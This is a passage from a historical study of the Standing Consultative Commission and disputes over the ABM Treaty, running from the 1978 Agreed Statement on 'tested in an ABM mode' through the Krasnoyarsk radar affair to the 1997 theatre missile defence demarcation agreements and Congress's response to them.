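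The Agreed Statement dealt with the SA-5 problem in a separate section. Each side agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time, and not to use air-defence radars as instruments for measuring strategic missiles. The Soviets could no longer defend the SA-5 radar's activity as instrumentation, even if that had been its real purpose.

### Which radars were exempt, and where they could stand

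After the initialling, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) explained how the two sides understood several paragraphs of the Agreed Statement. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978) gave the same explanation word for word. Each commissioner also declared the explanation part of the general understanding between the parties. In 1972 only the Americans had said what they thought "tested in an ABM mode" meant, but by 1978 both governments were on record with the same text.

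Both sides agreed that the phrase did not apply to radars built and used only as instruments for testing weapons or military equipment. A broad exemption would have let a government build a powerful radar anywhere and call it an instrument, so the commissioners specified where each kind of instrumentation radar could be located.

| Kind of instrumentation radar | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, with a potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
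| Phased-array, with a potential of three million or less, that measures strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, and places to which strategic missiles are launched for testing |
| Phased-array, with a potential of three million or less, that does not measure strategic missiles in flight | Anywhere, if its purpose is consistent with the treaty |
| Any radar that is not phased-array | Anywhere, if its purpose is consistent with the treaty |

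A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna, so it can follow many objects at once, as a missile defence must. A radar's potential is its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. A radar that emits 100,000 watts through an antenna of 30 square metres is exactly at the threshold of 3,000,000. This product roughly measures how well a radar can search for distant objects. Because the limit applies to the product, a designer cannot escape it by building a smaller antenna with a stronger transmitter.

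An agreed statement attached to the 1972 treaty had already used this threshold to restrict large phased-array radars. This probably made the number easier to accept, and it made the rule look more like an application of the treaty than an addition to it.

The SA-5's own radar turned mechanically and was not a phased array, so the siting rules alone would have let the Soviets put it anywhere as an instrument. A separate rule about air-defence radars stopped them from using it to measure strategic missiles.

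The commissioners also had to deal with radars that tracked missiles in normal operation. They listed ABM radars, early-warning radars, instrumentation radars, and radars for following objects in space or verifying treaties. Buchheim and Ustinov both described tracking strategic missiles as a function "inherent to" these radars when they operated in accordance with their missions.

The list protected the American radars that the Soviets had questioned, such as the one on Shemya Island and the new early-warning radars. Because the Soviet Union had early-warning radars too, each side had something to gain from a clear definition. Agreement was also easier because the SA-5 activity had already stopped, so the Soviets did not have to dismantle anything or admit to a breach.

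Many other radars could detect a strategic missile by accident if it crossed the area they were scanning during a test flight. The commissioners agreed that a missile's "passing" through a radar's field of view was not the same as tracking, which involves following the missile along its path. Neither side could use such an event to claim that the other was testing the radar in an ABM mode.

However, this rule also made a real test harder to prove. Outside observers can detect that a radar is transmitting while a missile flies past, but may not be able to tell whether its operators are following the missile. The definition also still relied on words about purpose, such as "used only as instrumentation equipment". The commissioners expected further doubts and agreed to bring to the SCC any ambiguity about whether the phrase applied to a particular radar that tracked strategic missiles, or whether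 such a radar was an ABM radar.

The parties began to apply the Agreed Statement on the day the commissioners initialled it. As with the 1974 dismantling procedures, they treated it as implementation of the treaty and did not wait for ratification. That reading is convincing for the definition, because both governments had promised in 1972 not to test in an ABM mode, and in 1978 they settled what that promise covered. The siting rules went a little further, since they assigned locations to instruments the treaty had not mentioned.

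The public learned little about this. In September 1979, the executive branch sent the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations a history of the commission. It mentioned "useful discussions" about certain provisions of the ABM Treaty, but not the agreement they had produced ten months earlier. The State Department's public account of the SA-5 case also ended with the Soviets stopping the activity. The Agreed Statement was still classified in 1990, although the government had by then described parts of it. Outsiders therefore could not compare Soviet conduct with the definition the two governments were using.

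### The rule of 1985

After the definition was agreed, the Soviets used air-defence radars at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, and the United States complained again. Part of the difficulty was the word "testing". Under the 1978 statement, neither side was to test air-defence equipment and ABM equipment at the same time and place. But a radar switched on to watch for aircraft is operating without being tested, and American analysts could detect that a radar was on more easily than they could establish why.

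On 6 June 1985 the commissioners signed a further text, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985). Each side would refrain from launching a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from the range, while air-defence equipment there was operating. This commitment no longer depended on whether the equipment was being tested.

The new text did not redefine "tested in an ABM mode" and left the rest of the 1978 agreement unchanged. Applying a definition requires finding out enough about each case to decide whether it is a forbidden test or permitted instrumentation. The 1985 rule avoided this by banning the whole situation in which the question came up. If the air-defence radars were off during every missile test, nobody would need to work out what they were doing. The commissioners gave their aim as "precluding the possibility of ambiguous situations".

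A rule like this is easier to check, but it forbids some innocent conduct. The commissioners therefore allowed a test range to operate its air-defence equipment if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly during a launch. The range's government then had to notify the other side as soon as possible, and within 30 days at the latest, and describe what had happened. If necessary, it would provide more information voluntarily or hold consultations in the SCC.

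The duty to notify made the exception harder to abuse. Before 1985, the Americans had to detect a suspicious operation and then persuade the Soviets to discuss it. Under the new rule, a government that used its air defences during a test had to explain why. If it said nothing and the other side's sensors had recorded the radar, it had broken a clear rule, whatever its reason for switching the radar on. The other government still could not be certain that an unidentified aircraft had appeared, but it would have found a long series of them, all arriving during missile tests, hard to believe.

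The technique worked here partly because the ban was easy to follow. Each country had only a few ABM test ranges and could usually schedule its missile launches for times when the air defences were off. If both countries had needed to carry out the suspicious activity every day, they would hardly have given it up to remove a doubt.

The Standing Consultative Commission presented the rule as a further development of the 1978 agreement, and the parties applied it from the day of signature. But this rule is harder to call an interpretation of the treaty, because the treaty had not required either country to turn off its anti-aircraft radars during a missile launch. The two commissioners created that obligation themselves. It supported an existing ban and applied only at test ranges, which may be why the parties could treat it as implementation.

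The two governments were a little more open this time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, the United States announced in June 1985 that it had signed two common understandings during the commission's two-month spring session, one related to the ABM Treaty and the other to the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

American accusations continued after the two sides agreed on a definition in 1978. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ban on testing air-defence radars in an ABM mode, though it acknowledged that it knew of no violation of the 1978 definition. It was judging Soviet conduct by the unilateral American statement of 1972, which the Soviets had never accepted and which the 1978 definition should have replaced. The commission could not make a government use the agreed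 definition when it accused the other side in public.

### Exact numbers or general words

Graybeal thought the 1972 negotiators had been right not to define "tested in an ABM mode" too closely. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979 that specific quantitative limits on such testing could have invited the other side to "design around the limitations". General language often left a government freer to challenge conduct that worried it, including conduct the drafters had not foreseen.

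He applied the same reasoning to telemetry, the data a missile sends by radio during a test flight. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to check compliance. A list of the data a country must not hide would also have revealed which data the United States needed and could collect.

In the same testimony, he also called clear, mutually agreed definitions essential, and said the parties had to agree on what an agreement limited and how far. His position makes most sense if exact terms set limits on what the parties may own and broader terms cover attempts to get round those limits.

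The 1978 statement mostly fits this advice. Its numerical threshold governed where instrumentation radars could be located, while it defined "tested in an ABM mode" by what a radar did. Events after 1978 also give Graybeal some support. The Soviets operated air-defence radars in ways that troubled the United States, without any known breach of the new definition. Whether or not they were exploiting the definition deliberately, they could see from it what was not covered.

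The opposing argument is that vague terms leave doubts that keep producing accusations. By 1990, some American supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted limits on the speed and range of target missiles in air-defence tests. Their main concern was Article VI's other ban, on giving air-defence systems the "capability" to counter strategic missiles. The commission had never defined "capability". The American government accepted that almost any air-defence missile had some slight capability against ballistic missiles, and that the treaty banned only a meaningful one. Deciding what was meaningful was largely a matter of judgement.

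A newer Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-12, showed why numerical limits might help. The Soviets had reportedly tested it against the SS-12, a missile with a range of about 900 kilometres. American officials suspected that the SA-12 might also have some capability against strategic missiles. But even the shortest-range American strategic missile, the Poseidon, could fly more than four times as far as the SS-12 and reached about twice its speed. A limit on the target's range or speed, set anywhere in that gap, would have clearly allowed tests against the SS-12 while banning tests against anything like a Poseidon.

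Graybeal's objection is weaker in a case like this. If negotiators can set the limit well below the point where the danger begins, a designer who builds right up to the limit gains very little. His objection is stronger where there is no such gap, or where designers can get the forbidden result without changing the quantity being limited. Negotiators agreed on speed limits in 1997 and left the 1978 meaning of "tested in an ABM mode" in place.

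### From first observation to agreement

American intelligence first noticed the SA-5 radar's activity in 1973. The United States raised it in the commission in early 1975, up to two years later, and the Soviets stopped soon afterwards. The two sides agreed on a definition in November 1978, almost four years after the complaint. The rule against operating air defences during missile tests followed in June 1985, about twelve years after the first observation.

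The commission therefore changed conduct much faster than it settled what the words meant. Some of the delay happened in Washington before the Soviets heard about the matter, and the 1985 rule was partly a response to newer activity. The slow pace did little harm, because the Soviets would have needed a long series of visible tests and modifications to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, and the Americans could keep watching for those while the two delegations worked on the text.

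## Disputes the commission could not settle, 1983 to 1989

The SCC had much less success with a Soviet radar under construction in central Siberia. The United States complained about it in 1983 and the Soviet Union agreed to tear it down in 1989, but the two delegations in Geneva contributed little to that result. In the same years, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty without seeking Soviet agreement, and the Senate responded by restricting a president's freedom to reinterpret treaties.

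### Where large radars could stand

A nationwide missile defence would need large radars, which take years to build, longer than the rest of the system, and are easy to see from satellites. The negotiators of 1972 therefore restricted them, so that neither country could build a nationwide defence before the other had time to react. But both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of a missile attack, and one radar can do both jobs to some extent.

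Article VI of the treaty addressed this problem by allowing each side to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar placed this way can detect approaching missiles, but it is less useful for directing interceptors over the country behind it.

Agreed Statement F, a text attached to the treaty, limited where a country could have phased-array radars with a potential above three million, a threshold the commissioners used again in 1978. A country could have these radars at its permitted ABM sites, at its test ranges, and on its periphery for early warning. It could also have them anywhere for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties. The treaty did not define a space-tracking radar, and by 1983 the two governments still had no agreed way to tell one from an early-warning radar.

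### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. It was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Work had been going on for several years, but cloud and long winter nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

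Two newspaper columnists wrote about the radar on 27 July, before the SCC discussed it. On 5 August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) urged the United States to abandon the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence.

General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, raised the matter that autumn with his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described their exchange, drawing on a leaked secret report. Ellis said the radar broke the rule on early-warning radars and asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides had settled the question. Starodubov refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft, and help verify agreements on the use of space.

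His answer relied on both purposes for which Agreed Statement F allowed a large radar anywhere. Ellis replied that the radar closely resembled others the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. It could not track Soviet spacecraft launches or landings from its position. Everard adds in *Arms Control Discourse* that it pointed at the horizon, where an approaching missile first appears, and faced away from most satellite orbits.

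American officials also suggested that the radar might direct a nationwide missile defence, but the evidence for this was much weaker. The radar operated at less than a tenth of the frequency of modern ABM radars, so it would have tracked targets less accurately and been easy to blind with a nuclear explosion. An American congressional team that visited in 1987 found windows on most floors and no protection against blast. The radar was almost certainly an early-warning radar built where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets probably chose the site to save money, since a legal alternative would have required one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

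In spring 1985 the Soviet delegation also told the SCC that nobody could find a violation before the radar began to work, according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985). Everard partly agrees. He argues that the treaty banned deployment, so an unfinished radar was only a potential violation, and that treating it as only potential would have left more room for private talks. But the negotiators had restricted large radars because they take so long to build, and a government that waited until the radar was switched on would have lost most of the warning time the rule was meant to provide.

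By then the SCC was losing the privacy that had helped it in the 1970s. An American newspaper quoted Starodubov's words in 1985, although the British government still told Parliament the following year that the proceedings were confidential (Hansard, 1986). Soviet delegates could no longer expect an admission of error to stay confidential.

### Soviet offers

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop construction of its Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States gave up its new early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had had radars at both sites since before 1972 and was replacing them with large phased-array ones. The Soviets considered these new deployments, and neither site was on the periphery of American territory. The Americans replied that Article VI restricted only deployments "in the future", and that a country could modernise a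 radar at a site it already had. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which gave instructions for talks in 1988 and is published in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains this argument.

This was a real disagreement about what the treaty meant. It was unclear from the text whether putting a new radar on an old site counted as deploying one in the future. The Soviets had claimed a right to modernise their own early-warning radars, so the two delegations might have written a rule that suited both. But the United States refused to link the subject to Krasnoyarsk, because it considered its own radars legal and the Soviet one illegal.

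Some Soviet officials knew the complaint was justified. One of them wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. In September 1987 the Soviets let the American congressional team inspect the unfinished buildings, and a month later Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted construction.

In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Soviets wanted that promise because the treaty impeded the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop a nationwide missile defence.

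### The review conference of 1988

The two governments reviewed the ABM Treaty every five years. Before the third review, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. They argued that the United States did not want to start any project the treaty forbade, whereas the Soviets could build a missile defence fairly quickly. The Defense Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the Soviets could soon equip the empty buildings and should not benefit from breaking the rules. Reagan postponed the decision and told his delegation to press the Soviets at the review.

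The delegation's instructions left it little to negotiate. It was to demand that the Soviets demolish both radar buildings and blow up the foundations. It was to avoid discussing technical matters or "the precise legal meanings" of the treaty's provisions, and to finish within a week. It was also to tell the Soviets that the review made the SCC's second session that year unnecessary.

The Soviet delegation wanted a broader discussion. Its *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) proposed that the two governments tell each other in advance about any large phased-array radar they planned to build and what it was for, that they agree on features that distinguished ABM radars from other kinds, and that Soviet representatives visit Thule. The delegation also wanted the SCC to continue the work that autumn. But it still maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar was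 for tracking objects in space. It offered to dismantle only the equipment, and only if the United States complied with the treaty in its 1972 form.

American officials did not believe that a list of features would work. They thought the features visible to satellites would not reliably separate ABM radars from early-warning radars, and that an analyst had to consider what other systems a radar might work with. Krasnoyarsk gives this view some support. When Everard compared the radar's characteristics with those of the three main types, they most closely matched space tracking, which was not its purpose. A requirement to give advance notice would have been easier to apply. The Soviets would have had to explain an inland radar before spending years on it, and the Americans could have objected while moving it would still have cost little.

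The conference ended on 31 August without a joint statement. The United States announced that new arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood.

### The admission of 1989

Gorbachev next proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. In May 1989 the Soviets reportedly offered to dismantle the radar completely, but still wanted an American commitment on the ABM Treaty in return. They dropped that condition in September, when Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze met American secretary of state James Baker in Wyoming. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty".

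This was more than six years after the discovery. The SCC had given the two governments a place to exchange arguments, but Gorbachev and his foreign minister took the decisive steps. They had several reasons to give way. The United States would not conclude the START treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. Both houses of Congress had voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation, and the Bush administration later said that these votes had done much to persuade the Soviets. Gorbachev's government also seems to have been less willing than its predecessors to defend whatever the military had built. It is hard to say which reason counted most.

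The two sides resolved a smaller dispute faster. In 1987 the Soviets dismantled some ABM radars at the Sary Shagan test range and moved parts to Gomel, north of Kiev, saying they would use them to tune antennas for the civilian economy. The United States called this an illegal deployment. The treaty did not define "deployment", but the 1978 Agreed Statement helped the American case. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, the statement ruled out deploying, for any purpose, radars of a type tested in an ABM mode outside ABM sites and test ranges.

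American inspectors visited Gomel in December 1987 at the Soviets' invitation and reportedly found the radar in pieces. The United States still considered it deployed, partly because the Soviets had built a base for it. The Soviets denied this but offered to destroy the parts, and did so the following winter under procedures both sides had agreed on. As in the concealment disputes of the 1970s, the Soviets changed their conduct without accepting the American definition.

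### How Washington decided what to raise

Disputes within the American government were as much of an obstacle as disputes with Moscow. The CIA's decision document contains a 45-page paper on what the American delegation should say at the SCC session that began on 9 October 1985. A covering memorandum describes the executive branch as "highly fractured" over its plans for the session, and says it had been so for several years. The paper went to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, so that he and the president could settle the disagreements.

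The agencies disagreed about whether to raise seven subjects at all. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to raise six, the American commissioner only one. Some of the disagreements were about weak evidence. The United States had accused the Soviets of breaking their 1979 promise to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. New intelligence put the figure for 1984 at about 28, and most agencies wanted to drop the matter, but the defence secretary's office wanted to pursue it. That office also wanted to repeat a warning about biological weapons that the United States had already given in nine sessions. The State Department agreed with the Soviets that the subject was outside the SCC's remit.

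Even routine work had become difficult. In April 1985 the Soviets proposed adding a second method of dismantling missile launchers on submarines, one the two sides had already negotiated in 1979. The defence secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs wanted to refuse because the method would help the Soviets reuse old submarines for other weapons. The State Department wanted to accept it in exchange for new rules on dismantling bombers, and the arms control agency wanted to wait. The commissioner wanted a broader package that would produce an agreed count of each side's weapons.

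The agencies agreed that the delegation would repeat the president's finding that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, demand that the Soviets dismantle it, and avoid detailed technical discussion of its supposed role in tracking spacecraft. The delegation would not renew an earlier American offer to have experts discuss that role. The Soviets had given the same explanation for two years, so the Americans had some reason to expect little from more technical talks. But the commission had made most of its earlier progress through such talks.

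The SCC did not settle a dispute over the word "rapid" in Article V of the ABM Treaty, which banned systems for the rapid reload of ABM launchers. In spring 1985 the Americans told the commission that in 1983 the Soviets had apparently reloaded launchers "in a relatively short period of time". The Soviet commissioner pointed out that this could mean an hour, a day or even a year. He recalled that in a 1975 conversation about reloading ICBM launchers, an American ambassador had said he meant minutes, perhaps an hour or two, and certainly not days.

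The Soviet commissioner had come close to offering an operational definition of "rapid", taken from a remark an American had made in 1975. The defence secretary's office wanted to explore it, and thought the time in the remark roughly matched what the United States had observed. If so, the definition would have supported the American complaint. But the State Department and the arms control agency thought it might be harmful to discuss the term before the American government had agreed on its meaning. In 1988 the delegation to the review conference was still under instructions not to respond to the Soviet definition or discuss an American one.

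Secrecy also caused trouble. The CIA director opposed giving the Soviets the date of the reloading because it might reveal how the United States had observed it. When the Americans complained that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry, the Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed to verify SALT II, but the United States would not tell them.

### The new reading of the ABM Treaty

In October 1985, McFarlane announced that the administration had a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Under the new reading, usually called the broad interpretation, the United States could develop and test space-based lasers and other new devices for SDI.

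The dispute was over the words "currently consisting of" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the kinds of equipment it listed, so Article V would not apply to a laser. Another attached text, Agreed Statement D, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", but it restricted their deployment and did not ban testing. Sofaer argued that this statement would have been redundant if the treaty's main articles already covered such systems. He also said that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit them.

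Defenders of the older reading replied that "currently" showed the list to be a set of examples. Agreed Statement D called the future devices "ABM systems", the same term that Article V used. The statement was not redundant, because it supplied a rough test under which a new device counted as part of an ABM system when it could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar.

The history also supported the older reading. Every senior American negotiator of the treaty except Paul Nitze rejected the new one. In 1972 Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, had told the Senate in writing that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. Senator James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had opposed it partly for that reason. Sofaer later withdrew his claim that the Senate record supported him.

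Agreed Statement D provided for the two sides to discuss limits on new kinds of ABM system in the SCC. The administration did not seek Soviet agreement to its new reading there, and the Soviet Union, which called that reading "a deliberate deceit", would not have agreed. The Soviets had publicly committed to the older reading, so the two delegations could probably have written that one into an agreed statement, as they had done with "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978, but the administration did not want to be bound by it.

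Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said that SDI tests would keep to the older reading for the time being. But the administration still claimed the right to use the broader one, and for nearly four years the Soviet Union refused to conclude START unless the United States gave up that claim. Each government was therefore holding up START because of what the other was doing, or claiming the right to do, under the ABM Treaty.

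### The Senate's condition of 1988

Many senators objected that they had approved the ABM Treaty based on a different explanation. Sofaer answered that a president could disregard much of what officials had told the Senate when it considered a treaty. In 1987 Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the older reading. The next year the Senate responded to Sofaer's argument when it considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.

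The Senate consented to the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. That understanding would be based first on the text of the treaty and the Senate's resolution, and then on what the executive branch had told the Senate. The United States would not "agree to or adopt" a different interpretation unless the Senate approved a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passed a law. The Senate voted 67 to 30 to reject an amendment by Senator Arlen Specter that was closer to the administration's view.

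The words "agree to" matter to a consultative commission because they cover readings that both governments accept as well as those a president announces alone. The condition formally applied only to the INF Treaty, but senators on both sides of the debate understood it as a principle for all treaties. An American commissioner could still help settle the meaning of a term that nobody had explained to the Senate, but if officials had explained it, the commission could fill in details but not change the explanation. An administration that wanted to leave a commission some freedom therefore had to be careful about how much it promised at the hearings. In the 1990s the Senate went further and set limits on particular commission agreements.

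### Soviet bad faith or American unwillingness

Reagan's officials mostly blamed the Soviet Union for the SCC's lack of progress. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, told the Los Angeles Times in March 1985 that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", whereas the problem was violations. He thought that the Carter administration had resolved earlier questions by accepting what the Soviets had done. Krasnoyarsk supports part of his argument, because the two governments agreed that an early-warning radar could not stand there, and the Soviet delegation gave a false account of what the radar was. An agreed description of a space-tracking radar might have made that account harder to maintain, but it would not have stopped the Soviets from lying.

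The commission signed no agreements during Reagan's first term, which Everard blames on American unwillingness to use it rather than on a fault in the commission. The papers of 1985 and 1988 give his view a good deal of support. Under them, American delegates were to repeat accusations and avoid discussing technical matters or the meaning of disputed words. Some members of the administration wanted to scrap the SCC.

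But in June 1985 the same commission agreed on the rule about operating air defences during missile tests, which neither explanation fits very well. The Soviets accepted a real restriction at their own test range. By late September the CIA had seen no breach of it, although the Soviets continued two related activities that the rule did not cover. The Americans negotiated and signed the rule while publicly accusing the Soviets of violating several agreements. According to Everard, the administration left the new rule out of its compliance report of December 1985 and still said that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty.

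The two governments probably managed to agree in June because they could accept the rule with little sacrifice and without admitting anything. To settle Krasnoyarsk, the Soviets had to destroy an expensive building, reopen a gap in their warning system and withdraw an explanation they had given for years, while the United States refused to offer anything in exchange. The Soviet commissioner had suggested a meaning for "rapid" that might have suited the Americans, but the US government had not decided what it wanted the word to mean, so bad faith and large sacrifices do not explain the failure to agree on it.

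## Where interpretation became amendment, 1993 to 2002

In late 1993 the Clinton administration asked the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to define the boundary between defences against strategic missiles, which the ABM Treaty restricted, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. The treaty itself did not define that boundary. The delegations signed an agreement on it in 1997, but the agreement never took legal effect. Congress held that it changed the treaty, and the administration eventually conceded the point. The Senate had still not voted on the agreement when the United States left the treaty.

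### The gap in the treaty

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had only limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theatre missile defences, which protect troops and cities in a region of conflict against short- and medium-range missiles. By 1993, American officials were asking whether the ABM Treaty covered these new systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000).

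The 1978 Agreed Statement had settled only what Article VI meant by testing in an ABM mode. The article also banned giving non-ABM systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", but the two sides had not defined which capabilities or which missiles this covered.

The *Interim Agreement* of 1972 offered some guidance on which missiles counted as strategic. It covered land-based missiles with a range of at least 5,500 kilometres, but also an old Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-5, with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. If the SS-N-5 was strategic, then arguably so was any missile with a longer range. This standard made little sense by the 1990s. Both countries had retired their short-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. By that standard, a defence against the CSS-2 would have counted as a defence against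 strategic missiles.

Speed was a better guide than range, but it gave no sharp boundary either. The CSS-2 reportedly reached about 5 kilometres per second and modern strategic missiles at least 7. If a radar first detects a warhead 500 kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds at the lower speed and about 71 seconds at 7 kilometres per second. A system that can intercept the slower warhead with time to spare may still hit some of the faster ones.

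The United States also had its own rule of thumb. In 1972 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate that a test should not count as an ABM test if the target flew no faster than 2 kilometres per second and was intercepted no higher than 40 kilometres. Officials later called these limits the "Foster box". A test outside the box was not automatically illegal, but it received closer review under the 1978 definition. Tests of a defence against the CSS-2 would have fallen well outside the box.

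### Four years of bargaining

The United States first proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia objected to the word "demonstrated", because an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles without being tested against one. Russia wanted a target limit of 3 kilometres per second and the same speed limit for the interceptor. A faster interceptor can defend a larger area because it can reach more distant targets in time.

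A cap on interceptor speed would have allowed the US Army's main new system, Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), whose interceptor reached about 2.8 kilometres per second. But it would have ruled out two designs the Navy was considering, with speeds between 4 and 4.8 kilometres per second. In 1994 the Americans offered to accept the cap for land-based interceptors and some ship-based ones if they could test faster interceptors up to six times a year.

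The Republicans won control of Congress that November and attacked these concessions. In January 1995, 22 Republican senators wrote that the growing list of detailed limits would turn the treaty into "an ABM/TMD treaty" (TMD stands for theatre missile defence). The commission did not discuss the subject for the first half of 1995, and the United States went back to limiting only the targets.

The presidents made most of the important decisions after that. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on general principles in May 1995, and a framework that November settled the rules for slower interceptors. The two sides remained deadlocked over faster ones until the presidents met in Helsinki in March 1997. Their joint statement, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), contained the target limits and the ban on space-based interceptors that the commission then wrote into a formal text. On 26 September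 1997 the commissioners of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements in New York.

### How the 1997 agreements classified a system

The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) dealt with slower interceptors. The parties would treat a land-, sea- or air-based system as complying with Article VI if its tests stayed within three limits:

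- the interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres per second;
- the target missile never exceeded 5 kilometres per second;
- the target missile's range did not exceed 3,500 kilometres.

A system within these limits was in a safe harbour, so its owner did not have to show anything else about what it could do. The attached common understandings closed some obvious loopholes. A missile tested even once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so a government could not relabel it for an inconvenient test. The parties would measure speed relative to the rotating Earth, which mattered because the ground at the equator moves at about 0.46 kilometres per second relative to the Earth's centre, or about 15 percent of the interceptor limit.

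The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster interceptors but did not automatically treat them as compliant. The parties promised to keep to the same limits on targets, and each government had to judge for itself whether its system complied with Article VI. Any other party with doubts could raise them in the commission. The statement also banned space-based interceptors against theatre missiles, and lasers or other devices in space that could do the same job.

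THAAD, for example, is a land-based system whose interceptor reaches about 2.8 kilometres per second. If the Army tests it against a target that flies 2,500 kilometres and peaks at 4.5 kilometres per second, all three numbers are within the limits, so THAAD complies with Article VI. Nobody needs to estimate how it would perform against a Russian strategic missile.

If engineers add a larger booster, as one of the Navy's designs did, and the interceptor reaches 4.5 kilometres per second, the system loses its safe harbour even though the target has not changed. The United States must then assess it under Article VI and the 1978 definition, and Russia may question the result. The Navy's Theater Wide system was in this position, with an interceptor speed just under 4.5 kilometres per second, and an American review concluded that it complied.

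If the Army then tested the original THAAD against a target with a range of 4,000 kilometres, the system would lose its safe harbour, and the United States would have to defend the test under Article VI. The same test with the larger booster would break the agreement.

The parties also agreed to exchange information about their systems, give notice of tests, and state each year whether they planned to develop still faster interceptors. These measures were meant to reassure Russia, which had failed to get limits on the number and location of American defences. Critics in Washington feared that Russia would use the consultations to delay American programmes, or that the United States would weaken its systems to avoid an argument. The administration replied that Russia had no veto and that all six of the main American theatre defence programmes could go ahead.

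### Why Congress called it an amendment

Three years before the signing, Congress had started to limit what the commission could do. Under Senator John Warner's amendment to the defence authorisation act for 1995, an agreement that "substantively" modified the ABM Treaty would not bind the United States unless the Senate consented to it as it would to a treaty. But legislators disagreed about what "substantively" covered, and the report accompanying the act asked the administration to consult the Senate on that question.

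The following year, the House of Representatives tried to settle the question itself. Under its bill, a defence fell outside the treaty unless it had been tested against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or further than 3,500 kilometres. This would have left the negotiators with almost nothing to discuss. The final law used the same figures but required only that any agreement with stricter criteria go to the Senate.

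Congress also used its control of spending. It made some of the commission's 1997 funding conditional on a report from the president about the agreements, and in June 1996 the Senate voted to extend a ban on spending to implement any agreement on theatre defences, according to the Congressional Record.

Warner had been secretary of the Navy during the ABM negotiations. In the Congressional Record's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), he said the negotiators had never expected the ABM Treaty to apply to defences against short-range missiles. If he was right, any agreement that restricted those defences took away a right the United States already had.

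Even if one doubts Warner's account of 1972, the agreement on faster interceptors supports his conclusion. Before the agreement, the United States could test a fast theatre interceptor against a target with a range of 4,000 kilometres if it could show that the test was not in an ABM mode. The agreement prohibited that test altogether.

The ban on space-based interceptors was more debatable. The administration argued that the treaty already covered them, because nobody could tell a space-based theatre interceptor from a banned space-based ABM interceptor. A strategic missile spends longer above the atmosphere than a theatre missile does, so an interceptor in space that could hit a theatre missile could hit a strategic one more easily. This is a good technical argument, and if it is correct, the ban only confirmed an obligation the United States already had.

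Many of the members who demanded a vote disliked the ABM Treaty and wanted to reopen the whole debate about it. But some senators who supported the treaty also wanted to vote on the agreements, to protect the Senate's role, so partisan hostility does not fully explain the demand.

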